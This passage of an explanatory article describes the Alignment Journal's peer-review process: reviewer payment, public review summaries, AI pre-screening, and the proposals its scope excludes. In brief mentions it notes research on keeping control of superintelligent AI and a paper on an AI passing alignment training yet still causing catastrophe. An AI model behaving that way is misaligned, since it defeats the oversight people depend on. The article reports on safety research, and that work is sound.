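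Several people who worked on the proposals in earlier sections have roles at the Alignment Journal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the off-switch paper, is one of eight senior editors, and Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are among seven advisers. According to the journal, a senior editor usually recruits another researcher to manage the review of a paper, and the whole board hears appeals. Advisers do not normally handle papers. Three sources are supporting the launch with money or help in kind, including two funds that give to AI safety, so the journal shares the field's dependence on a few donors.

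The journal lists submissions publicly to find critics whom the author would not have thought of. Anyone can volunteer to review a submission, although an editor decides whether the volunteer has the right expertise. Authors can suggest reviewers too, but editors will typically invite at most one of them. This combines the forum's advantage, that people review what interests them, with some assurance that every paper the editors send out will get a careful reading.

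Reviewers also get paid. In its plans, the Alignment Journal expected to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and gave one possible scale. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. Writing the public summary would add $300. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, and then the summary, would earn

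2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

Payment might persuade an expert to put in the extra hours a public review requires. The journal's planners also expect problems. Editors might pay their friends more, and reviewers might suspect that praise earns more than criticism. Some government researchers cannot accept the money, though they could have it sent to a charity.

The planners tested a cheaper version on the proceedings of a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, where reviewers could earn up to $500 and each paper cost about $850. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. A conference deadline may explain the prompt first reports as well as the money does. The planners had not yet sent the payments or surveyed the reviewers when they described the trial, so it provides little evidence about whether paying reviewers makes them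 find more errors.

### Keeping the objection with the paper

The journal's most promising idea for this problem is the review summary, which it first called a "reviewer abstract". When the journal accepts a paper, one of the reviewers writes up to about three paragraphs for people deciding whether to read it. The summary describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and how it relates to earlier work. The journal publishes it with the authors' abstract.

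If the journal had published the off-switch paper, a reviewer could have warned alongside it that the robot may stop deferring when people make too many mistakes. Anyone who found the paper would have found the warning too, whereas readers of the disputed fisheries papers had to find the rebuttals separately. The journal's acceptance criteria also include giving serious caveats a suitably prominent place, such as the abstract. Someone could still leave a caveat out of a TED talk, but a journalist who checked the talk against the paper would see it quickly.

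The authors do not have to agree with the summary. If they cannot persuade the reviewer or the editor to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. The planners feared arguments over this, but there were very few at ODYSSEY.

A larger gap is that readers are most likely to miss the objections that were serious enough to prevent publication. The journal keeps its reviews of rejected papers confidential, although reviewers may adapt their own comments and post them elsewhere. It also requires nearly every author to post the paper on a preprint site such as arXiv before submitting it. The editors could therefore reject a paper because a reviewer found a fatal flaw, and the preprint would stay online with no sign of the objection. The same could happen when authors withdraw a paper over its summary.

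The journal also plans to use AI to check papers before they reach reviewers. At first, a program will point out mistakes that an editor can easily confirm. If it proves accurate, it might later send papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. Reviewers may also get a more detailed AI report, but only after they have written their own, so that it does not influence what they look for.

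Authors and reviewers may use AI too. Managing editor Jess Riedel expects the editors can reject poor submissions by hand for now, whether or not AI wrote them, but is unsure how soon they will need automated help. LessWrong's moderators faced the same question when chatbot-assisted posts began arriving in large numbers, and now use an automatic detector.

### Which proposals the journal will miss

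The Alignment Journal accepts and encourages negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, impossibility proofs, and failed attempts to formalize an idea when the reason for the failure is clear. This gives critics a reason to write up an objection that might otherwise remain a forum comment. Carey's reply to the off-switch paper and Barnes and Christiano's account of obfuscated arguments both seem to be the kind of work the journal encourages.

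A conceptual argument can qualify if it is "precise enough to be wrong". But editors will reject without review any research agenda or position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They are also unlikely, for now, to review work on AI governance or AI's effects on society. These rules make sense for a small journal that has to find qualified reviewers, but they exclude many of the proposals that most need review.

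Musk's plan for a curious AI would never reach the journal, because he explains it in interviews and has no paper to submit. Karnofsky's case for tool AI was part of a long post about whether to donate to a charity. A proposal in a shared draft stays there unless its author decides to finish it. Someone who has spent months developing a theory with a chatbot can submit it, but if the editors reject it at once, they may not learn which step of the argument fails.

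*Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, one of four papers under review in October, examines the limits of 23 methods for keeping control of a superintelligent AI, including debate, Scientist AI, shutdown buttons and assistance games such as the off-switch game. The people who proposed these methods did not have to submit anything for them to be examined. If the paper passes review, a newcomer could look up a method there and find objections that are now scattered across many papers and posts. Another of the four is about when an AI could pass an idealized form of alignment training and still cause a catastrophe.

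A journal can cover only a small part of what people write about AI safety. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counted 707 manuscripts on arXiv and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, and both numbers will have grown since. The journal's planners consider about $3,000 per paper a reasonable average to spend on reviewers. At that price, reviewing those forum posts would have cost about $6.4 million. Many posts are short and would need less, but few people are qualified to review them, and they have their own research to do.

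Reviewers could instead choose important posts themselves, without waiting for submissions. The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, mostly in economics and policy, has considered doing this. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), staff asked whether they should still evaluate an October 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord about the limits of reinforcement learning. Ord had estimated some of its numbers from incomplete published charts. The post became better known after a themed week on the Effective Altruism Forum in February. The Unjournal was still deciding in April, six months after Ord posted it.
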